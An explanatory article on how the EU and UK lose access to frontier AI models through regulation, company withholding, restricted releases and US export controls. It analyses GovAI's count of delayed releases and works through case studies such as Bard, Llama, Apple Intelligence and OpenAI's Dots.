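# Jurisdictions that regulate frontier AI and then lose access to the models

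## What it means for a jurisdiction to lose access to an AI model

A jurisdiction (a country, state or bloc with its own laws and regulators) loses access to an AI model when people or public bodies there cannot use or examine a model that is available elsewhere. This can last a few weeks or indefinitely. The loss matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies, most of them American, make these models, so nearly every other country has to import them.

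The European Union is the usual example. Companies have released some AI products there late or not at all, which people in the field call withholding. Euronews (2026) reported that companies most often blame EU data protection law, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act.

### How models reach users, and how companies block a country

Most people use a model through a web or phone app such as ChatGPT. Software developers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model. Large businesses often use a cloud platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, which offers models from several makers. Some companies also publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines.

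A company can release a model through its API and its web app on different days, so some people in a jurisdiction may have access while others don't. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, developers in the EU got the API at the same time as Americans, but ordinary users there waited another 71 days for the web app. Claude 3 Opus was the highest-ranked model in the world at the time.

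Geofencing means blocking a service for users in a given place, and how it works depends on how they reach the model. With an app or an API, the company runs the model on its own servers and can check every connection. The first check is the user's internet (IP) address, which gives a rough location. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) reports that early ChatGPT users also needed a phone number from a permitted country. Payment is another check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that OpenAI will block customers who pay from an unlisted country and may suspend accounts that connect from one.

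These checks may still show the error message to a customer who has come home from an unsupported country, in which case OpenAI suggests clearing the browser's cache. People the company does mean to block can get around the checks with a virtual private network (VPN), which relays their traffic through a computer somewhere else. *State of AI* (2026), a study of requests passing through the service OpenRouter, sorted users by billing address because IP location is usually too imprecise. A billing address may not show where a user is either, since some people pay through a third party or share a company account.

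Customers of a cloud platform choose a data-centre region, and the platform may offer a model in only some regions. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found geofencing of this kind in commercial use at all four providers in the study: Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. These controls mostly govern where the platform receives and processes a request, which need not be where the customer is. Ansari also rated geofencing against twelve combinations of adversary and skill level. Six did not apply, and of the other six, Ansari judged it adequate against two, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two.

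When a company releases a model's weights for download, it has little except a licence to control who uses them, because nothing in the downloaded file checks whether users comply. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denies the rights to its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) to individuals who live in the EU and to companies with their main place of business there. End users of products that contain the models are exempt. Meta's guidance for developers explains that an EU resident who works for a non-EU company may use the models at work but not for personal projects.

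Bao and colleagues tried to measure how much scientists used ChatGPT despite restrictions on access. They had ChatGPT rewrite thousands of scientific abstracts, most of them from before its release, and trained a classifier to tell the rewritten versions from the originals, partly by words that early ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". They then applied the classifier to preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. They estimated that by August 2023 ChatGPT had helped with about 12.6% of preprints, and that use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI did not permit it.

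More than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, so the finding is largely about Chinese scientists, who had good reason to want help with their English. Bao and colleagues accounted for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and the gap remained. The gap also appeared before 31 August 2023, when Baidu opened Ernie Bot, the first major chatbot legal in China, to the public.

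The study covers scientists in 2023, before OpenAI tightened its blocks in July 2024. Geofencing probably works better on companies, which sign contracts and worry about lawsuits, than on individuals. A public agency that wants to publish its test results is more like a company, because it can hardly base an official finding on an account that breaks the provider's terms.

### The three EU laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018 and governs what organisations may do with personal data. It affects AI companies because their training data contains a lot of personal information and their chatbots collect more from users. National data protection authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

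The Digital Markets Act (DMA) binds "gatekeepers", a few very large platform companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated. It has applied since May 2023, and the first gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024. Among other things, they must let competitors' products work with their own. The Commission can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover for a breach, or up to 20% for repeat offences.

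The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI by level of risk and places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of developers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the main duties: technical documentation, information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk", have further duties. The Act presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

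These duties apply to any model that a company has placed on the market since 2 August 2025. In EU law, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the Union. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Nobody could enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models, gained the power to investigate and the Commission gained the power to fine.

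Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Act's highest fine, €35 million or 7%, is for practices that it bans outright. According to *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The law did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

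### Five ways to lose access

The most direct way for a jurisdiction to lose access to an AI model is through a regulator's order. An order from Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT out of the country from 31 March to 28 April 2023.

Much more often, a company decides for itself and cites local law. In June 2026, Apple announced that its new assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). Apple wrote that the Digital Markets Act (DMA), as regulators read it, would force it to give any rival assistant deep access to users' devices, and that the Commission had turned down every compromise, including an 18-month phase-in. The Commission blamed Apple, according to Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (2026).

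9to5Mac's *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU* (2026) explained that Europeans would still get the assistant on Macs, because the DMA's gatekeeper duties do not cover Macs. That makes it hard to argue that the DMA had nothing to do with the decision to withhold it from iPhones, whoever was being unreasonable. The assistant runs on Google's Gemini models, which Europeans can use through Google, so they lost access to a product but not to the models behind it.

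Companies also delay or withhold models for reasons unrelated to local rules. GovAI found delays caused by a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or an unfinished product. OpenAI leaves China, Russia and Iran off its list of supported countries, and China also restricts ChatGPT itself.

Under restricted release, also called trusted access, a company gives a model only to organisations it has chosen, as OpenAI did in 2026 with GPT-5.5 Cyber. This excludes almost everyone, at home and abroad, but a company can also restrict access by country. AFP reported on 26 June 2026 that OpenAI had confined the limited release of a new model to the United States (Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026).

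Finally, the company's home country can impose an export control, a restriction on supplying a technology to foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Geofencing could not satisfy the order because it checks users' location, not their nationality. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

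Users can see the same error message regardless of why a model is unavailable. Identifying the reason takes judgement, and a company with an unfinished product has some incentive to blame a regulator. GovAI worked from public sources and called its conclusions about the reasons tentative.

### Market access and oversight access

So far, "access" has mostly meant market access, which is the ability of a jurisdiction's residents and businesses to use a model. Oversight access means that evaluators or regulators can test the model or inspect the company's records about it, whether or not the model is on sale there. Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves, while auditors check the company's conduct and records against a standard or a law.

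From August 2025 to August 2026, Europeans could use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but the EU's AI Office had little power to inspect them. The AI Act's duties already applied to newly released models, yet the Office could engage with the companies only informally, as Christoph describes it, and could not demand documentation or source code. Its staff could question the models through ordinary accounts, but they depended on the companies' cooperation to learn anything about their internal workings. Some companies did cooperate. Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office spent the year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them.

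A regulator can get access to a model that has no general release in its territory. Anthropic released Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, so ordinary European customers could not buy it, but EU authorities obtained access in September 2026. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) focused on the delay.

People easily confuse market access with oversight, partly because anyone who can buy a model can test it to some degree, which provides a little oversight. How useful that testing is depends on what the evaluator needs to find out.

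### The argument in four premises

GovAI published its study to help governments weigh the aims of regulation against the risk of losing models from their markets. Usually people count that loss in convenience and economic growth. A more pointed worry is that a jurisdiction which regulates frontier AI could end up less able to supervise it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Rules on AI lead companies to withhold models from the jurisdiction that makes the rules.
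2. Evaluators in that jurisdiction cannot reach a model that a company has withheld.
3. Without the model, the jurisdiction becomes worse at evaluating and auditing frontier AI, and at regulatory learning, the knowledge that comes from seeing a technology in use and supervising it.
4. Better rules could prevent this.

Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the next. The claim that rules cause withholding depends on companies' motives, and Apple and the European Commission disagree about the motive for withholding even a single product. The claim that evaluators cannot reach a withheld model holds only if they need a model to be on the market to get access to it. The claim that regulators lose skill depends on their learning mainly from models sold in their own jurisdiction, but they might also learn from another government's tests or from older models.

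Changing a jurisdiction's rules can restore access to a model only if those rules caused the loss. If the EU lacks access because of an American export control, or because a company has chosen to show the model only to a few partners, rewriting the GDPR, the DMA and the AI Act would not help, and the EU's evaluators would still be worse off.

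## How often models are withheld from the EU and UK

In a June 2026 study, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) estimated how many models reach the EU and the UK late or never, and how many of those were delayed or withheld because of a law. Its researchers listed 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the US, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or absence.

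### What the count includes

The US is the baseline, so the total excludes models that companies withheld everywhere, including in the US. GovAI also separated public releases from restricted ones.

The 375 releases average about four a month. Nobody produces four world-leading models a month, so most of them must be smaller versions, updates, or models some way behind the best. In its main figure, GovAI also counted a two-month delay the same as a non-release, and a minor update the same as a flagship model.

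### The results

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all 375 releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Approximate number of releases (calculated from the share) | 41 | 26 |
| Share of Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Wait for the world's top-ranked model | 71 days, web app only | none |

Roughly nine in ten releases reached Europeans at the same time as Americans. GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases in total, but it seems to have counted a model twice if it came late to both the EU and the UK. The approximate counts for the two places add up to 67, and rounding could account for the missing one. Dividing 68 by 375 therefore gives 18%, well above the rate in either place.

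Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, so the other three must have a combined EU rate below 11%. How far below depends on Meta's share of the 375 releases. If Meta made a quarter of them, for example, it would account for about 24 of the EU's 41 cases, and the other three would have a combined rate of about 6%.

GovAI found that images, audio and real-time video seem to face greater barriers than text, and Meta's best-known refusals to release models in the EU fit that pattern. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* reported on a model that could handle video, audio and images as well as text. Llama 4, whose licence excludes EU residents, is also multimodal, and TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported that Meta released it everywhere except Europe.

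News coverage makes EU access look worse than GovAI's count does, but both can be accurate because a product can launch late even when the model behind it is available. Markeviciute (2025) wrote in *Consumer waiting game* that major tech products typically reach the EU three to five months after the US, and sometimes nearly a year after. Meta's chatbots inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram took 18 months to reach the EU, as TechRepublic reported. Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of search results, took nine months and then launched in only eight of the 27 member states, according to Euronews. Search engines and messaging apps are subject to their own laws, so judging by their launch dates overestimates how often the models themselves are missing.

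### The 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus

GovAI also checked whether Europeans ever lacked access to the world's best model, as ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the index as its aggregate measure of model capability. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model, and the EU waited once, from early March to mid-May 2024, for web app access to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

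Ten weeks is a long time for a model to lead that ranking. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. A European who had to wait ten weeks for a leading closed model today would usually get it before a downloadable model matched it.

But the wait didn't affect the API, which most evaluators want because they test a model by sending it thousands of prompts from a script and recording the answers. Doing this through a chat website is slow and unreliable. A European lab could have started testing Claude 3 Opus through the API on the same day as an American one.

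The lab could not test the consumer product. A company normally gives the model in its web app standing instructions and extra features, which can change how the model behaves. The app also had no ordinary EU users whose complaints a regulator could have learned from. Because of the delay, the EU missed some regulatory learning but very little evaluation.

Evaluators lose more when a licence excludes Europeans from using a model's weights than when a web app launches late, because anyone who downloads the weights can study the model's internal workings, which an API does not normally allow. The headline rate does not distinguish between the two. Meta, which publishes weights, is also the company that most often keeps its models out of the EU.

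Some Europeans don't regard a delay as a loss. Věra Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the GDPR, accepted that products might arrive "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else" in exchange for more certainty that they do good, according to CEPA. A delay of seventy-one days is within that range. The consumer organisation BEUC and the privacy group noyb likewise maintain that developers should build products that protect their customers, TechRepublic reported. This position is reasonable for consumers, who may be safer for having waited, but not for evaluators, whose job is to find the problems and who gain nothing from starting late.

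### How many delays a law caused

GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation and judged that nine others had a different main cause. The remaining three are in neither group in its summary.

GovAI called regulation the main cause in the 56 cases, though not necessarily the only one. If a legal review and an unfinished translation both delayed a model, it would count once, under whichever cause the researchers thought mattered more. To decide, they would have to judge whether the model would have arrived on time if the law had been different, and companies rarely publish enough to settle the question.

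Companies do not always name a law when they explain why they withheld a model. Silicon UK reported that a Meta spokesperson, speaking about the company's multimodal Llama, blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" without naming one. Even when a company does name a law, that law's role in the decision may be uncertain. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) looked at several delays from that year and found a different law at issue in each: the DMA for Apple, the AI Act for OpenAI and the GDPR for Meta. Apple was reportedly worried about having to open its system to competitors, but the firm thought the link between that worry and the delay remained unclear.

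The cause is even harder to identify in OpenAI's case. In October 2024 OpenAI launched Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, in the UK but not in the EU. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and CEPA noted uncertainty about whether a model that can recognise emotions in speech is legal. The UK has no AI Act, so the difference could be due to that law, but the ban did not apply until February 2025 and does not cover someone chatting at home. Careful researchers could attribute the delay to the AI Act, the GDPR or OpenAI's caution. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay or non-release.

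Companies also have reasons to shape the public record. In *Why OpenAI's Voice Mode, Meta's Llama and Apple's AI won't be coming*, Davies (2024) reports experts saying that regulation explained the delays but that companies might also be using them as a tactic to slow the rules down. If so, a count based on company announcements will overstate the role of law. Few companies volunteer that they ran out of computing capacity, which skews the count the same way, so the nine non-regulatory cases are probably a minimum.

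Even so, GovAI would have to be wrong about 22 of its 56 regulatory cases, with no offsetting errors in the other direction, before regulation accounted for only half of the total. It seems safe to conclude that regulation caused most of the delays, but risky to rely on the exact figure of 56.

Public discussion of the study has been less careful than the study itself. John Lidiard, one of its authors, said outright that European rules, above all the GDPR, had caused companies to hold back some models, a firmer claim than the study's "tentatively attribute". Markeviciute's article quoting him, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, opens by saying that the rules are stalling AI adoption, but GovAI measured when models became available, not how many Europeans used them.

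GovAI says its technical reports get extensive feedback but no formal peer review. The lack of peer review matters more for the attributions than for the release dates, because the attributions depend on judgement, while anyone can check the dates.

### Why the EU waits more often than the UK

The UK inherited the GDPR when it left the EU, so the two places have broadly similar data protection law. GovAI found that data protection, especially the rules on training models with personal data, was the main regulatory barrier in the study, but that regulatory barriers were still greater in the EU than in the UK. GovAI thinks this is likely because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models.

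Language support, the DMA and the AI Act could also explain differences between the EU and the UK. A company that launches in English first will reach the UK before most of the EU, and GovAI lists language support among the non-regulatory causes. The DMA and the AI Act apply in the EU but not in the UK.

Language and other practical problems can't explain the whole gap between the EU and the UK, provided that GovAI sorted the cases roughly correctly. The EU had about 15 more delayed or withheld releases than the UK over the eight years. Even if all nine non-regulatory cases had happened in the EU, which is unlikely, they would account for only nine of those 15, leaving about six.

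Recent guidance supports the idea that the texts of the two laws matter less than how regulators apply them. On 8 October 2026 the UK's Information Commission set out what it expects of companies that develop generative AI. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson compared this with the position of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. Jameson concluded that the two broadly agree but differ in practical detail, in the documents they require and in how they treat special category data (sensitive information such as health or religion). The UK was still clarifying its rules months after GovAI's dataset ends, so its advantage was only that its rules were somewhat clearer than the EU's.

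If similar laws produce fewer delays in one place than in the other, a jurisdiction may be able to reduce withholding by explaining its law sooner, without rewriting it. Enforcement also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the EU's extra delay would have been avoided with earlier guidance.

### The AI Act and the recent fall in delays

*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) highlighted the contrast between the two laws when GovAI released the study. This contrast complicates the argument about losing access, which is usually about AI regulation, because most of the delay came from the GDPR, a general privacy law that the EU adopted before modern chatbots existed.

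But the AI Act has had little time to cause delays. Its duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten of the 96 months in the dataset, and nobody could enforce them yet. The Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, came two months after the count stopped. TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 1 Aug 2026* (2026) links that date to new transparency obligations. Figueiredo reported that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later. The ten months do show that companies didn't pull their models out of the EU as soon as the duties began.

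GovAI found that delays and non-releases generally became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was delayed or withheld in either the EU or the UK.

The fall is probably real, but luck could explain some of it. At the eight-year average of about four releases a month, the four companies would have released about 20 models between January and May 2026. If each had an 11% chance of coming late to the EU or not at all, the chance of all 20 arriving on time would be about 10% (0.89<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.10). With 40 releases, which may be closer to the current pace, it falls to about 1%. The true chances are somewhat higher because delays tend to cluster, since one company's legal worry can hold up several models.

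GovAI suggests two reasons for the improvement. Companies may have grown from research organisations into commercial ones, with proper compliance departments and more to gain from selling everywhere. Or EU and UK regulators may have clarified how data protection law applies to services built on language models. Companies with good compliance departments should also be able to cope with the AI Act, but if the improvement came from regulators explaining an old law, a new one could bring back the uncertainty and the delays.

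According to Markeviciute, the European Parliament is considering amendments, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, that would make the data rules more workable for AI development. The EU is also reviewing its copyright rules, and Markeviciute thinks applying them too rigidly could make the most advanced models harder to get.

### Beyond the four companies and after May 2026

The developers in the dataset, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are all American. It leaves out Chinese developers, France's Mistral, and American companies such as xAI, Microsoft and Apple. Mistral would presumably release its models at home first, so adding it might lower the EU's rate. Adding Apple would probably raise it if product features counted as releases. Apple kept its new Siri off European iPhones in June 2026, with no timeline for its arrival (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence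 is delayed in Europe*).

In September 2026, Google also blocked Gemini Spark, an assistant that runs errands on the web, in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Google gave no reason, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google adds three features to its AI plans*. Neither the DMA nor the AI Act applies in the UK or Switzerland, so those two laws can't be the whole explanation unless Google handles Europe as one region. Someone coding this case by GovAI's method would have very little evidence to use, and would also have to decide whether an assistant counts as a model release.

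The first five months of 2026 also brought several restricted releases, among them Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Rosalind. GovAI mentions these separately, and they don't count against the clean record for public models. It also points to the American export controls of June 2026 and suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is. Counting public releases against a US baseline is a poor measure of that barrier. When Anthropic responded to the export controls by switching off its models for everyone, Europeans and Americans both lost access, so there was no gap between them to count.

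## Why a company delays or withholds a model

Unless a government orders a model off the market or forbids its export, the company that made it decides where to release it. If a release might break a local law, the company can launch anyway and accept the risk, or hold the model back until the law is clearer or the product has changed.

### The choice as a calculation

Suppose launching a model now would earn the company R each month, and waiting would cost it T months of those earnings. Launching also carries a probability p that a regulator or court will find a breach, which would cost the company L. On average, the company does better by launching now if R × T is greater than p × L.

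As an invented example, let R be €20 million, T three months and L €2 billion. Waiting then costs €60 million. If the company's lawyers put the chance of a breach finding at 5%, launching has an expected cost of €100 million, so the company waits. At 2%, the expected cost is €40 million, so it launches. The two options cost the same at 3%. Nobody can estimate a legal risk to within a percentage point, so two sensible companies could read the same law and choose differently.

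The €2 billion figure is invented but plausible for the largest companies. In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Fines are only part of L. A company may also have to withdraw a product that customers depend on, and a ruling against one model may apply to every other model the company trained the same way.

Unclear law can delay a release as much as strict law. Suppose a strict but clear rule makes the company spend €30 million on notices to users and a form for objections. Complying removes nearly all of the legal risk, so the company launches and ends up €30 million better off than if it had waited three months. If a vague rule would instead probably allow the product unchanged but leave a 5% chance of the €2 billion loss, the company waits. This assumes that the company can meet the strict rule at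 once. If the work took three months, the strict rule would delay the product just as long.

Waiting makes sense only if the risk is likely to fall in the meantime. If the company expects the law to stay vague for the product's whole life, say two years, withholding the model would cost it €480 million in lost earnings. That is far more than the expected loss of €100 million from releasing it, even if the longer exposure doubled the risk. A company therefore has the best reason to wait when a regulator is about to clarify how the law applies.

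R matters just as much. Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models, so it earns little directly from a European who downloads one. If R were €1 million a month, Meta would hold a model back at any risk above 0.15%. This may be one reason GovAI found the highest rate of delays at Meta. Companies therefore lose the least revenue by withholding open-weight models, which are also the models evaluators can study most closely.

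If R were €200 million a month, the company would launch at any risk below 30%. In July 2025 OpenAI wrote in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that EU member states were among its top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers. As a company's European revenue grows, the same legal uncertainty should hold back fewer of its releases. This fits GovAI's finding that delays became rarer.

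Withholding a model does not always remove all of the loss L. When Meta trains on its European users' posts, the GDPR applies whether or not Meta releases the model in Europe. Only the part of L that depends on the release should affect the decision.

### Training on personal data under the GDPR

In most of the data protection delays that GovAI found, the main legal question was whether a company may train a model on people's personal data without asking them.

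Under the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six legal bases to use personal data, and two of them are realistic for training. One is consent, which each person has to give actively. A company that trains on web pages cannot get consent from the millions of people the pages mention. The other is "legitimate interests", which does not require the company to ask people. The company must have a real and lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's. People can also object to the use of their data.

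AI developers mostly relied on legitimate interests as their legal basis for training, but at the start of 2024 the EU's regulators had not agreed on whether training qualified. Sensitive data, such as health information, made the question harder. The GDPR generally forbids using it without explicit consent or another narrow exception, and any large collection of web pages or social media posts contains some.

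In June 2024, Meta was planning to train its Llama models on the public posts of adults in Europe. According to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*, Meta argued that the models needed this data to reflect Europe's languages, geography and culture. The privacy group noyb complained to 11 national authorities. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which leads the supervision of Meta because the company's EU headquarters is in Dublin, asked Meta to pause the plan, and Meta did so on 14 June.

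In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on the question, and the Board adopted one on 17 December. The Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, but only case by case. It listed measures that could help a company pass the test, such as leaving out certain sources and letting people object before training starts. It did not approve any company's training, and it left sensitive data out of the opinion.

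The European Data Protection Board considered whether a trained model itself contains personal data, in which case the GDPR covers the model's later use as well as its training. It concluded that a model is anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting data about people in the training set, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. If a company has trained a model unlawfully, an authority can impose remedies as severe as deleting the model, which could cost a frontier developer as much as a large fine.

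In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that EU rules overstate this danger, because someone who has only the model must attack it to learn anything about the training data. One kind of attack tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose Alice uses it to look for her neighbour Neil and finds a record with his age, job and postcode. Unless the training data covers the whole population, the record could belong to someone else who shares those details. To learn Neil's income, she would also need everyone with those details to earn about the same. Guessing an unknown training item from scratch is also hard, because an item with 64 or more bits of information is as hard to find as a random cryptographic key of that length.

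This argument is strongest for tables of records. Language models sometimes memorise passages of text, as Domingo-Ferrer acknowledges, and an attacker who can get a model to repeat a passage doesn't need to guess it. The Board's test is also less strict than the assumption Domingo-Ferrer criticises, because a company may show that its model is anonymous. This is hard to do for a model trained on much of the public web, so a company that relies on anonymity still faces some legal risk.

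Meta tried again in 2025. It would notify its EU users, honour all objections and leave private messages out of the training, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025) in April. Meta also pointed out that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. On 21 May the DPC announced that Meta had made the improvements the regulator had requested, including clearer notices and an easier objection form, and asked Meta to report on how the changes were working. Two days later a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training. It began on 27 May, more than 11 months after the pause.

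Regulators and a court resolved the dispute without new legislation. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would write into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI.

Meta's newest product shows how much more confident companies have become. Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user, launched in the EU in December 2026. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) reports that the standard version lets Meta use people's conversations to improve its models unless they switch that setting off. Consent under the GDPR requires an active choice, so Meta is presumably relying on legitimate interests, the legal basis that was in dispute in 2024.

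### Five late or missing products

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Wait | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | 21 March 2023, US and UK | 13 July 2023 | 114 days | Local regulations, in general terms |
| Meta's multimodal Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | None; the licence excludes EU residents and companies | No release | Unpredictable regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 days | The Digital Markets Act |
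| OpenAI's Dots, for individuals | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 64 days | None at launch |
| Meta's Muse | 8 September 2026, US | 7 December 2026 | 90 days | None at launch |

**Bard.** On 10 May 2023, Google opened its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, to more than 180 countries and territories, but left out the EU and Canada. Google said on its help page only that it would expand in a way consistent with local regulations and its own principles. In June it told the DPC that it planned to launch in the EU that week. The DPC replied that it had received neither a detailed briefing nor a data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires before risky uses of personal data. Google postponed the launch.

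A month later Google launched with clearer information and more controls for users, and it agreed to report to the DPC after three months. The regulator had asked for something specific, Google could supply it in weeks, and launching without it would have invited enforcement. In the calculation, T was small and p was high. The earlier part of the wait is harder to explain, because the DPC said it had not yet seen the documents it would have needed to raise an objection.

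In July 2024, a month after pausing its training on Europeans' posts, Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model in the EU. According to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, Meta wanted to avoid charges, bans or fines under privacy law. The text-only Llama 3.1 remained available to Europeans. Meta had also withdrawn generative models from Brazil after the country's data protection authority rejected part of its privacy policy.

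Meta still planned to release the multimodal model in the UK, where the dispute over training ended sooner. BusinessGhana's *Meta AI is finally coming to the EU but with limitations* reports that the UK regulator also asked Meta to pause its training. Meta made its objection process slightly easier, then launched its Meta AI assistant in the UK without an explicit objection from the regulator, which promised to monitor the situation. Meta announced in September 2024, three months after the pause, that it would resume training in the UK, but in the EU it had to wait until May 2025.

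The EU exclusion in the Llama 4 licence dates from Llama 3.2, the first multimodal version. It probably helps Meta argue that it has not offered the model in the EU, but it does not protect Europeans whose data Meta may have used in training. Meta's brief statement about unpredictable regulation did not explain why a model trained on text was safe to release and one that also handled images was not.

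Apple announced in June 2024 that it might not release Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU that year. According to TechInformed, Apple worried that the Digital Markets Act's rule on working with rivals' products could force it to weaken its own and "risk user privacy and data security". An EU spokesperson replied that gatekeepers were welcome to offer their services if they complied with the rules on fair competition. Macs in the EU got the features on the same day as Macs in the US, as also happened with the new Siri two years later.

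Google could remove most of its legal risk by supplying documents, but Apple is certain to lose an advantage on launch day if it has to open a feature to its rivals. Clearer guidance would help Apple only if the guidance were favourable.

The DMA may not account for the whole five-month delay. Apple Intelligence worked only in English until the software update that brought it to European iPhones, which also added French, German, Italian and Spanish. Even without the DMA, most Europeans would have had to wait for a version in their own language.

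Dots are ChatGPT agents that keep working between conversations, each on its own cloud computer. When OpenAI launched them in September 2026, it excluded individual Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give no reason for the exclusion. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that business plans had wider access from the start.

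OpenAI was not withholding GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots. On 9 October it offered individual Pro users in all supported regions a new Astra-compatible feature in Codex, its coding tool. Evaluators in the EU could therefore test the model, but they could not use an individual account to see how it behaved as a permanent assistant with access to someone's email.

The exclusion of users in the UK and Switzerland suggests that data protection law is the reason, because both countries have laws similar to the GDPR but are outside the DMA and the AI Act. Under data protection law, a business customer usually has the main responsibility for the personal data it puts into a tool, and the provider acts on its instructions. When an individual subscribes, most of that responsibility falls on OpenAI, and an agent that reads someone's inbox handles data about everyone who has written to them.

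This is inferred from who was left out, and there are commercial explanations too. Faisal reports that OpenAI had signed up British retailers including Tesco and John Lewis by December, but that payments through Dots still worked only in the US.

OpenAI had staggered the release of an earlier agent, Operator, in a similar way. Operator, which used a web browser on its user's behalf, reached the UK and several other countries in February 2025, and the EU and Switzerland on 13 March (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries*, 2025). But OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that the EEA, the UK and Switzerland would all get Dots at the same time, along with subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan.

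**Muse.** Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported the launch in September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a US release and doesn't mention Europe, so most of the world had to wait along with the EU. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch three months later. GeekRadar's account of the EU launch gives no reason for the gap, though it mentions that Meta combined global services with local partners, which take time to find.

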